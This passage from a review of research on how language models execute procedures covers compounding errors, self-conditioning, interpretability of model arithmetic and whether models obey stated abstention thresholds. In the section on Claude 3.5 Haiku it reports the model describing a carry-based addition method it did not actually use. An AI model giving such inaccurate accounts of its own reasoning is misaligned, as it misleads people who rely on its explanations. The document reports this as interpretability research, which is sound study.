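If r is 0.0001, for instance, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that gave the same 63% at 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. When errors build up as in the first case, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then drops steeply, without any change in the model's method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they scrambled the disks' labels so that the models could not recite a memorised solution, and they supplied a rule that determines which disk to move at every step. Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve. The formula for independent errors fitted the data badly. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many kinds of decline, so the match shows only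 that accumulating slips could have caused the collapse.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on addition did not follow the curve until the prompt imposed a particular digit-by-digit method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, its errors on ordinary addition came partly from lacking a single procedure to carry out.

The slip view also has trouble explaining errors that recur at the same step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for two of the Apple puzzles and measured their accuracy on each move. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini had a low error rate on every move. In the checkers puzzle, it made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few, and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on a larger version. When asked again, the models usually gave the same wrong answer. The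 difficult moves also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone does not explain them. A model would probably not repeat a slip on a second try, so these errors look more like small gaps in the procedure.

### Testing execution alone

Planning and execution are hard to separate in a puzzle. Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem with a task that gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and answers with the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7.

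Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per step.

The models could do the separate parts of the task, looking up words or adding pairs of numbers, almost perfectly over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. These results are good evidence for the slip view, because the models could do every part of the procedure and the inputs became no less familiar as the task went on.

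Nearly all the models started almost perfect, but the larger ones lasted for many more turns. The compounding formula helps explain why. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69 steps to the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, while raising it from 99.9% to 99.95%, a gain a tenth as large, adds about 693.

Writing out reasoning made a larger difference than model size. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could process in a single turn and still give the correct total at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning text, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 handled no more than six. With reasoning text, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. That error rate would be more than good enough for the melatonin task, which allows about one error in 3,000 steps,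 but looking up a number is far easier than judging a paper.

These figures date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced all four. The single-turn test is also less sequential than it seems, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated it with multiplication of small matrices (square grids of numbers), where order matters. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and writing out their reasoning again helped a great deal.

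A newer test does not allow regrouping. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a 32-character code. The computation takes 196 requests to outside programs, which do the arithmetic. The model must carry four large numbers from each request to the next, and a single wrong digit ruins the result. On one provider's servers, it produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs it finished. If every failure was a slip, its accuracy was about 99.75% per step.

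Another 71 runs never produced a code, although some were development runs that the researchers had stopped. Many of the rest ended early or got stuck in loops. Seven of the long runs skipped the same eight rounds out of 64, and no successful run did. So even with a completely explicit procedure, some runs failed by miscopying numbers and others by departing from the sequence of steps.

### Errors that lead to more errors

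In the running-total task, accuracy on single steps fell over successive turns. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations: the model's context (all the text it has to take into account) was growing longer, and it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

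Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The drop was smaller in larger models, and the largest, with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect. But the more errors the researchers planted in the history, the less accurate the models became, including the largest ones. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context.

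*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for long written answers. Changing how much of the earlier answer was correct affected the accuracy of what followed, and length had a separate effect. The correctness of the whole answer so far had about twice as much effect as the correctness of the last ten items.

When a model's error rate rises during a task, the compounding formula overstates both the length of task it can complete and the benefit of improving the model. Suppose the error rate starts at 0.1% per step and grows by 0.1 percentage points every 100 steps. The chance of a perfect run falls to 50% after about 285 steps, compared with 693 if the rate stayed constant. Halving the error rate throughout would extend the 285 steps to about 436, whereas halving a constant rate would double the number of steps.

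Second, self-conditioning makes errors cluster, since each one raises the chance of the next. But it cannot cause the first error, because until then the history contains no mistakes. A run stops being perfect at its first error, so self-conditioning does not explain why Qwen3-32B lost its perfect record within 15 turns. It matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes. In a reasoning model, it could also begin before the first wrong answer, if the model makes mistakes in its reasoning text.

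Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in failed runs by AI agents on three more realistic tests. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures were similar, for instance when an agent kept rephrasing a search that had already failed. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such runs are mistakes. An agent might also repeat itself because it has no better option.

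Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models: their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely text. The models' reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers, so they may have worked out the total afresh. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Prompting models to check their earlier work did not reliably help, because the checking used up context and introduced new mistakes. Keeping only the most recent turns did help, but this only works for tasks that don't depend on older information.

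### Slip or continued pattern

Applying the rule at turn 100 requires only the dictionary, the latest total and the new word, so whether the answer at turn 40 was right doesn't affect the calculation. It is therefore questionable whether an error that depends on earlier errors is still a slip.

On this view, a history full of errors leads to more errors because it distracts the model. A person who has just made several mistakes may likewise get flustered and make more without forgetting how to add. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was clean, so they could evidently still carry out the procedure that late in the task. Other distractions do similar harm. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B number its answers as it processed 400 records. The model made no counting errors in 20 runs, but it miscounted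 in every run when a block of irrelevant text came before each record.

The other reading is that the model is predicting how the text will continue. Pre-training rewards likely continuations, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong one. Sinha and colleagues offer this explanation, and point out that the same tendency lets models learn from examples in a prompt. It would also explain why size doesn't help, since larger models are better at picking up patterns. But it is awkward for the slip view, because if wrong answers make more wrong answers likely, the same may be true of right answers, and a model's accuracy after a clean history would then partly come from continuing a pattern. Pushkin and Abbé found something like this in GPT-5.2, which was much more accurate over a run of eight checkers moves when it got the first one right, though a right first move may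 just be more common on easy stretches.

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each new record came with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps. These results seem to support the second reading, but Serval warns that they don't prove the model continues patterns, because adding one to the previous number is a valid way to count. A person who trusted the previous line would make the same mistake, and by Sinha and colleagues' measure of step accuracy, every step after the change would be correct.

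Comparing new errors with old ones is more informative, because a distracted model should make all sorts of errors, while a model that continues a pattern should make errors like those already in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, made this comparison with reasoning models and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They showed each model a wrong solution and asked for a new one. The new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions the models produced without seeing it, even when the models were told that the first solution was wrong.

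That result favours the second reading, at least for attempts at the same problem. It also qualifies the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning. On difficult problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, one wrong draft in the context reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 65% to 41%, even with thinking. The difference may be that the models' reasoning ignored the earlier work in the running-total task, whereas Cheng and colleagues told the models to check the draft before solving the problem. Thinking seems to protect a model better when it starts again from the rule than when it works through a wrong draft.

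Neither reading alone fits all the evidence. The models that do almost perfectly with a clean history have a usable procedure, but text already in their context interferes with it. The size of this effect varies widely between models. With one wrong draft in context, GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half its accuracy on each of the four mathematics contests in Cheng and colleagues' study. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 percentage points on any of them, and Gemini 3 Pro at most about 4.

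## The view that training can produce real algorithms

A model's right and wrong answers don't show whether it has a procedure that it sometimes carries out incorrectly or no procedure at all, so some researchers look inside the network. They record its activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output, and work out what these represent. They then change or delete some activations and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

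This work gives the clearest evidence that a network can learn a complete procedure, at least when the network is small and trained on a single task. In general-purpose models, researchers have mostly found messier mechanisms.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network did modular addition, in which sums wrap round, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Their network added numbers from 0 to 112 and wrapped round at 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

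The network had turned addition into rotation. The 12-hour clock shows the method on a small scale:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At 30° per hour, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°.
2. Add the angles. The sum, 420°, is a full turn plus 60°.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the sum. The answer 2 matches exactly and scores 1. The answer 3 is 30° away and scores 0.87.
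4. Repeat at another speed and add up the scores. At 150° per hour, 2 scores 1 again but 3 scores −0.87. The right answer now has a total of 2, and no wrong answer has more than 1.

The real network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and gets those of the sum from identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It used five speeds, so its score for a possible answer c to a + b was roughly a weighted sum of five terms:

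cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If the five terms had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing the five speeds from its output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else improved it slightly. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons (calculating units) in its middle layer with the formulas they had inferred, and accuracy did not change.

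The network first memorised the examples, over about 1,400 passes through the training data. The rotation method formed over the next 8,000 passes, but the network still failed on new pairs. Its accuracy on them then rose to nearly 100%, while training removed what it had memorised. This delayed generalisation is the grokking that Dziri and colleagues looked for in GPT-3 and did not find. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours the rotation method, which needs smaller weights than memorising does. Their networks never made the shift without weight decay or a similar pressure. The delay disappeared when there was enough training data.

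After 9,000 passes, the network still failed on new pairs, so a tester would have concluded that it had only memorised its training examples, even though most of the general method was already in place. Failure on unfamiliar inputs is therefore weaker evidence against a procedure than it seems, because the network may have partly learned one.

Training on ordinary addition can also produce a complete algorithm. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add multi-digit numbers and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases, leaving no known way for it to fail.

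### Arithmetic from many small patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how Llama3-8B and three other general-purpose models, none trained specifically to do arithmetic, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few components copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, where the later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, account for most of the result.

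Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond to a remainder, or to the size of one of the two numbers.

No single pattern is precise enough to give an answer, but several together can be. Suppose a model is asked to subtract 68 from 226. One group of neurons boosts numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts 140 to 160, a third boosts even numbers, and a fourth boosts numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 gets all four boosts, so the model gives that answer, although no neuron has done the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

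The researchers tested the account by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. On problems that fitted the pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. It did not fall further because the remaining patterns still favoured the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched each problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

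On problems the model got wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer a weaker total boost than on problems it got right, even though slightly more of them matched. These errors are hard to classify as either shortcuts or slips because the model used the same method whether it succeeded or failed. In Pythia, the patterns built up gradually from early in training and explained most of its arithmetic throughout, with no late shift like the one in the modular addition network.

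The study tested the models only on answering at once, with no written working. The models also treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to use the column-by-column method that children learn. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model might work differently if it read digits separately.

A set of heuristics can still be fairly general. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models used many of the same neurons for an equation, a word problem and a line of Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared mechanism rather than from separate mechanisms.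 However, these neurons help produce the answer, so the copying may have carried over the answer instead of repairing the calculation.

### A method that differs from its description

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds numbers. They built a substitute network whose parts are easier to interpret, used it to form hypotheses, and tested those hypotheses on the original model.

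To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The traced method is also correct, but it has no carry. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a different way. Zhang proposed much the same cause for the gap between stating and applying a rule. A correct explanation is therefore poor evidence of how a model reached its answer, even when the answer is also correct.

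The stored fact about 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic exercises. The model used it to predict the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and to work out the year of the 36th volume of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When the researchers replaced the fact with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. A pattern memorised from written sums is unlikely to explain this, so the model seems to have learned a reusable piece of addition.

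These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Why one network learns to multiply and another does not

If a small network can learn a complete method for addition, it is puzzling that much larger ones have failed at multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* by training two small networks with the same design to multiply four-digit numbers. One got fewer than 1% of new problems right, and the other got all of them right.

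The network that failed was trained by standard fine-tuning on only questions and answers. The one that succeeded was trained by implicit chain of thought, in which the examples at first include every step of the working. Each pass through the data removes a few more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remain and the network has to do the calculation internally.

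Long multiplication requires storing intermediate results. In 12 × 34, the rightmost digit is 2 × 4, or 8. The next column adds two products, 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, to get 10, which gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. The last column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, so the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products, four in its own column and six in the columns to its right, which affect it through carries.

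The successful network computes products of digit pairs in its first layer and stores them at different positions along the text. When it writes a digit of the answer, its second layer retrieves the products for that column from those positions. Bai and colleagues could read the column total, including the carry, much more accurately from the successful network's activations than from the failed network's.

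The failed network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four in the middle. It got about 81% of individual digits right, which was almost useless for whole answers. Bai and colleagues describe it as stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. A likely reason is that partial progress on a middle digit barely reduces the error. Three of the four products in a column still aren't enough to determine the digit, so training does little to push a network that has two of them toward a third.

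To test this diagnosis, the researchers trained a network of the same design with the extra task of predicting the column total at each digit. It reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working. The design could therefore hold the procedure, and the failed network had lacked suitable training. This is good evidence that some failures reflect incomplete training.

The multiplication results are weaker support for the idea that training finds procedures without help. Both successful networks learned from intermediate results that people had selected from the standard method, whereas the modular addition network learned to use rotation without such guidance. The tests also used only four-digit numbers, and GPT-3 failed on larger multiplications even after Dziri and colleagues trained it on written steps.

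The study also doesn't show that standard training always fails. A 12-layer version did no better than the small one, but Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning brought a model with 2 billion weights to 95% accuracy. Their experiments therefore don't support the broader claim that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, which appears in a University of Chicago news article about the study, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*

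The difficulty may also depend on how the problem is presented. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the digits involved are far apart only because a language model reads them in a line. If the products are arranged in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to do the multiplication.

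### Newer evidence from carries, boxes and shuffles

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched Olmo-3-7B for the carry, an intermediate value that a procedure would need. Olmo-3-7B is an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. A simple classifier could read the carry from the model's activations. But when Dalton altered the activations so that a carry of 0 should become 1, or the reverse, the answer rarely changed as predicted. One method of replacing activations gave exactly the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test cases, and a second method never did. The model may hold the carry without using it in that form, or the tools may have missed the place where the model uses it.

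The model's written working had a clearer effect on its answers. When Dalton blocked the final version of the model from attending to the two lines that computed and then applied a carry, its answer changed more often than when Dalton blocked two random lines. So part of the procedure may lie in the text a model writes. Dalton knows of no study that has established that a reasoning model contains a conventional algorithm.

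*The Shape of Addition* (2026) also attributes errors to the carry. It treats most wrong digits in language models' sums as correct single-column additions with the wrong carry, which would make them slips in an otherwise sound procedure. This assumes that the models usually add single columns correctly, which the paper tests separately.

Language models can also use hidden shortcuts in tasks without arithmetic. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read a list of objects in boxes, then instructions to add, move or remove objects, and finally had to name the contents of one box. The models gathered the relevant information only when they reached the question, instead of following the obvious procedure of updating the boxes after each instruction.

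To handle "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models mainly attached a mark to the jar that made them less likely to name it in any box. This always works in the standard test, because there is only one jar. Tang and colleagues wrote new cases where they expected it to fail. In one, Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, and the instruction removes the pill from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the pill out of Box 3 in 56% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. When an instruction removed an object and a later one put it back, the smaller model left it out in 62% of cases and the larger in only 1%. Cancelling the mark restored the missing pill in about three-quarters of the failures, which is good evidence that the mark caused them.

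A model trained on New York taxi journeys showed a similar weakness. According to *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* in Communications of the ACM, it gave usable routes, but the street map researchers reconstructed from it contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers added closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes.

Longer training does not always replace a partial method with a complete one. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to track the order of objects through a series of shuffles. After five million training updates, one network working with four objects tracked their exact order reasonably well for only the first nine of 100 shuffles. After that, it still identified whether the order was an even or odd number of swaps from the start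 with 99.7% accuracy. This narrows the 24 possible orders to 12, and the network did no better than chance at choosing among those. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, sometimes learned to track the order exactly.

Transformers can follow longer sequences by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes this procedure, in which three layers are enough for eight shuffles. Each doubling of the length takes another layer, so a network with a fixed number of layers can follow only sequences up to a certain length this way. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a more general result that, if a standard conjecture in computer science holds, no such network can track shuffles of five objects over unlimited lengths in a single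 pass. Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit in principle, but when ten models had to follow 1,000 room swaps in each of five documents by reasoning alone, three got all five documents right and five got at most one right.

### When a set of heuristics becomes an algorithm

A table of all 12,769 sums would give the same answers as the rotation method, which raises the question of what a set of heuristics lacks if it covers every possible input.

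An algorithm can contain memorised parts. The school method of addition depends on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses entries from the same table. Beyond the table, the school method repeats the same few steps for every column, with the carry linking each column to the next, so a short list of rules covers numbers of any length.

The traced part of Haiku's method has no such loop. It gives the right answer whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. That is easy enough for two-digit numbers, but the sum of two six-digit numbers may exceed a million, and the estimate would still have to be within 5 of it. The method could therefore work every time for small numbers and fail for large ones, even if the model carries it out the same way.

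A large set of heuristics therefore works as well as an algorithm for someone whose inputs all fall within the range it covers. It can fail when the task grows longer or the rule changes, and people can easily misjudge the range. The models that marked removed objects had a method that covered every case in the standard test but failed when there were two pills.

Researchers may also mistake an algorithm for a set of heuristics because they describe it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives an example from networks that had learned modular multiplication. Earlier analyses had found many frequencies inside these networks, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. The many frequencies appeared because those analyses used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, the networks turned out to use the same rotation method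 as for addition, after one extra step that turns multiplication into addition.

That step works by writing each number as a power of the same base. When numbers wrap round at 7, for instance, 2 can be written as 3² and 6 as 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. Multiplying 2 by 6 then becomes a matter of adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 243. Both 243 and the ordinary product, 12, leave a remainder of 5.

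Some of the apparent disorder in general-purpose models may have a similar explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, which can encode both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. They propose that the models add by rotating these points, much as the small network did. Nikankin and colleagues consider such wave-like features only part of a wider collection of heuristics. The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels, since a neuron that responds to remainders could be one component of a rotation.

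This is the best evidence that results from small networks carry over to larger ones, but it covers only addition. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. Their own network learned a single task, training on the same examples thousands of times with a penalty on large weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms even for modular addition.

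None of these studies traces the strongest models of 2026. Those models' success with the invented rules in ICLWorld suggests that they have more general methods than the ones researchers found in Llama3-8B, but doesn't show what those methods are. The traced tasks are also mostly arithmetic and tracking, where each step has one correct result. In the melatonin task, a model could compare all its estimates with the cut-off correctly and still choose the wrong papers because the estimates were poor.

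## Whether models apply a threshold they are given

To apply an explicit threshold, a model has to estimate a quantity and then compare it with the threshold. Only the estimate requires judgement. A clean test of the comparison is to change only the threshold, which should shift the model's decisions in a predictable direction.

### From a scoring rule to a threshold

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. It proposes rewarding models for abstaining (declining to answer) and stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining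 earns t, a number between 0 and 1.

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 on average, which is just p, while abstaining earns t for certain. The model should therefore answer only when

p > t

If abstaining earns 0.75, a model that is 70% sure should abstain and one that is 80% sure should answer.

A penalty for wrong answers also sets a confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If p is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) × L is above zero, which happens when p > L / (1 + L). A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9.

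Bets imply thresholds too. A bet that wins r points with probability p and otherwise loses 1 point is worth taking when p × r − (1 − p) is above zero, or

p > 1 / (r + 1)

A bet that wins 2 points is worth taking if the probability of winning is above one third, and a bet that wins 19 is worth taking if it is above 5%. This assumes that only the average result matters. Someone who dislikes risk could reasonably turn down a bet that the formula favours.

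An outsider can check two consequences of the rule without knowing p. Raising the threshold must never increase the number of questions a model answers, and a model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 must also decline it at 0.9. A model that breaks either condition is not applying the threshold to a fixed estimate. Meeting both conditions is much weaker evidence that a model applies the threshold, since a model that always abstains also meets them.

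### Frontier models told the price of a mistake

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores. With a 1-point penalty for each mistake, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question if the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 if it did. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

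At the two higher thresholds, however, all four models would have done better by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) quotes their scores on the penalty scale, where a model that never answers gets 0. At a threshold of 0.75, the scores ranged from −0.05 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.31 for GPT-5, and at 0.9 from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

A model can get a score like that without making many mistakes. With a penalty of 9, a model that answers 100 questions and gets 80 right earns 80 points and loses 180, for an average of −1. It needs more than nine right answers for each wrong one to score above zero.

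Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence, but the scores alone cannot distinguish overconfidence from a failure to apply the threshold. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and the threshold is 0.9. If the model estimates its chances at 95%, it will answer, having applied the threshold correctly to a wrong estimate. If it correctly estimates its chances at 80% and answers anyway, it has ignored the threshold but gets the same score.

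Another result from the same paper shows that a model can respond strongly to a scoring rule without comparing its confidence with a threshold. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini left 63% of the questions unanswered. When the prompt told it to guess, that fell to 1.5%, and the share it got right rose from 16% to 22%. Telling a model never to abstain sets the threshold at zero, so the model can obey without estimating its chance of being right.

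### One line of wording against the number

In a November 2026 study, Moon tried to separate models' responses to the threshold from their responses to the wording around it. The main experiment covers 12 checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in training, from four families of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). For each family, Moon used a version saved after supervised fine-tuning, one saved after preference training, and the released model.

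The questions were short and factual, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from well known to obscure. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and stated what abstaining would earn. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

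| | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should raise it. Someone who saw only the 91% figure would probably conclude that the models were applying a strict threshold.

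Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. At the same threshold of 0.75, and without the added line, the model abstained 24% of the time when Moon expressed the rule as a penalty, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases. It abstained 55% of the time when the prompt gave no threshold and only told it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

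A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, which limits what the results from the 12 checkpoints can show. Moon also tested eight other open models, with up to 32 billion weights. Four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

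It is also possible that the models followed the rule but gave their own answers a very low probability of being correct. A model that puts nearly every answer below 50% should abstain on almost every question at all three thresholds. The released OLMo 3 would have to have put its answers below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions. When forced to answer those 483, it was right 32% of the time, so this explanation is not absurd. Moon accepts that the flat abstention rate shows the models broke the rule only if one assumes that their estimates were reasonably accurate.

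This defence does not work for the prompts without the line. With those prompts, models declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. A fixed estimate cannot produce that pattern, but the stated threshold might have shifted the model's estimate, and some reversals may be noise.

The size of this effect depends on what counts as abstaining. Three of the four families rarely abstained openly, and the language model that graded the replies counted some evasive ones as abstentions. When Moon counted only open abstentions, reversals fell to at most 2.3% of questions in those three families but stayed between 32% and 54% in the OLMo 3 checkpoints. The evidence of contradictory decisions is therefore solid for OLMo 3 but weak for the other families.

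### Supplying the probability

A model could fail to follow a threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy. Moon therefore supplied an estimate in the prompt, which contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and then the threshold. The model had to either give the answer or abstain. At 70%, it should give the answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if the threshold is 0.9. At 95%, it should give the answer under both thresholds, and at 40% it should abstain under both.

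To score the results, Moon measured how much the model's tendency to give the answer fell when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, for supplied probabilities between those two thresholds. Moon then subtracted the corresponding drop for probabilities outside that range, where the change in threshold should make no difference. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

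A model whose switching points exactly match the thresholds may still score only 0.22, or even 0.05, on this measure if it shifts gradually enough from abstaining to answering. Moon therefore also estimated the probability at which each checkpoint switched. For the released OLMo 3, the switching points were 55%, 64% and 68% when the thresholds were 50%, 75% and 90%, a rise of 13 points instead of 40. In the Tulu 3 checkpoints, the switching point fell as the threshold rose.

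OLMo 3's result is the easiest to interpret because the model relied almost entirely on the probability it was given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted their own estimates of whether the answer was right about as heavily as the given probability, so their decisions reflect both a failure to apply the threshold and a failure to rely fully on that probability.

When Moon replaced the real question with a mention of an unnamed quiz question, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Those checkpoints could apparently make some use of the two numbers when the prompt contained little else. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did fairly well even with a real question, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide whether to answer questions themselves, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. This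 looks like another case of the gap between knowing a rule and using it, because the models responded to the threshold when the comparison was set out for them but barely did when they had to make it unprompted.

### Training a model on thresholds

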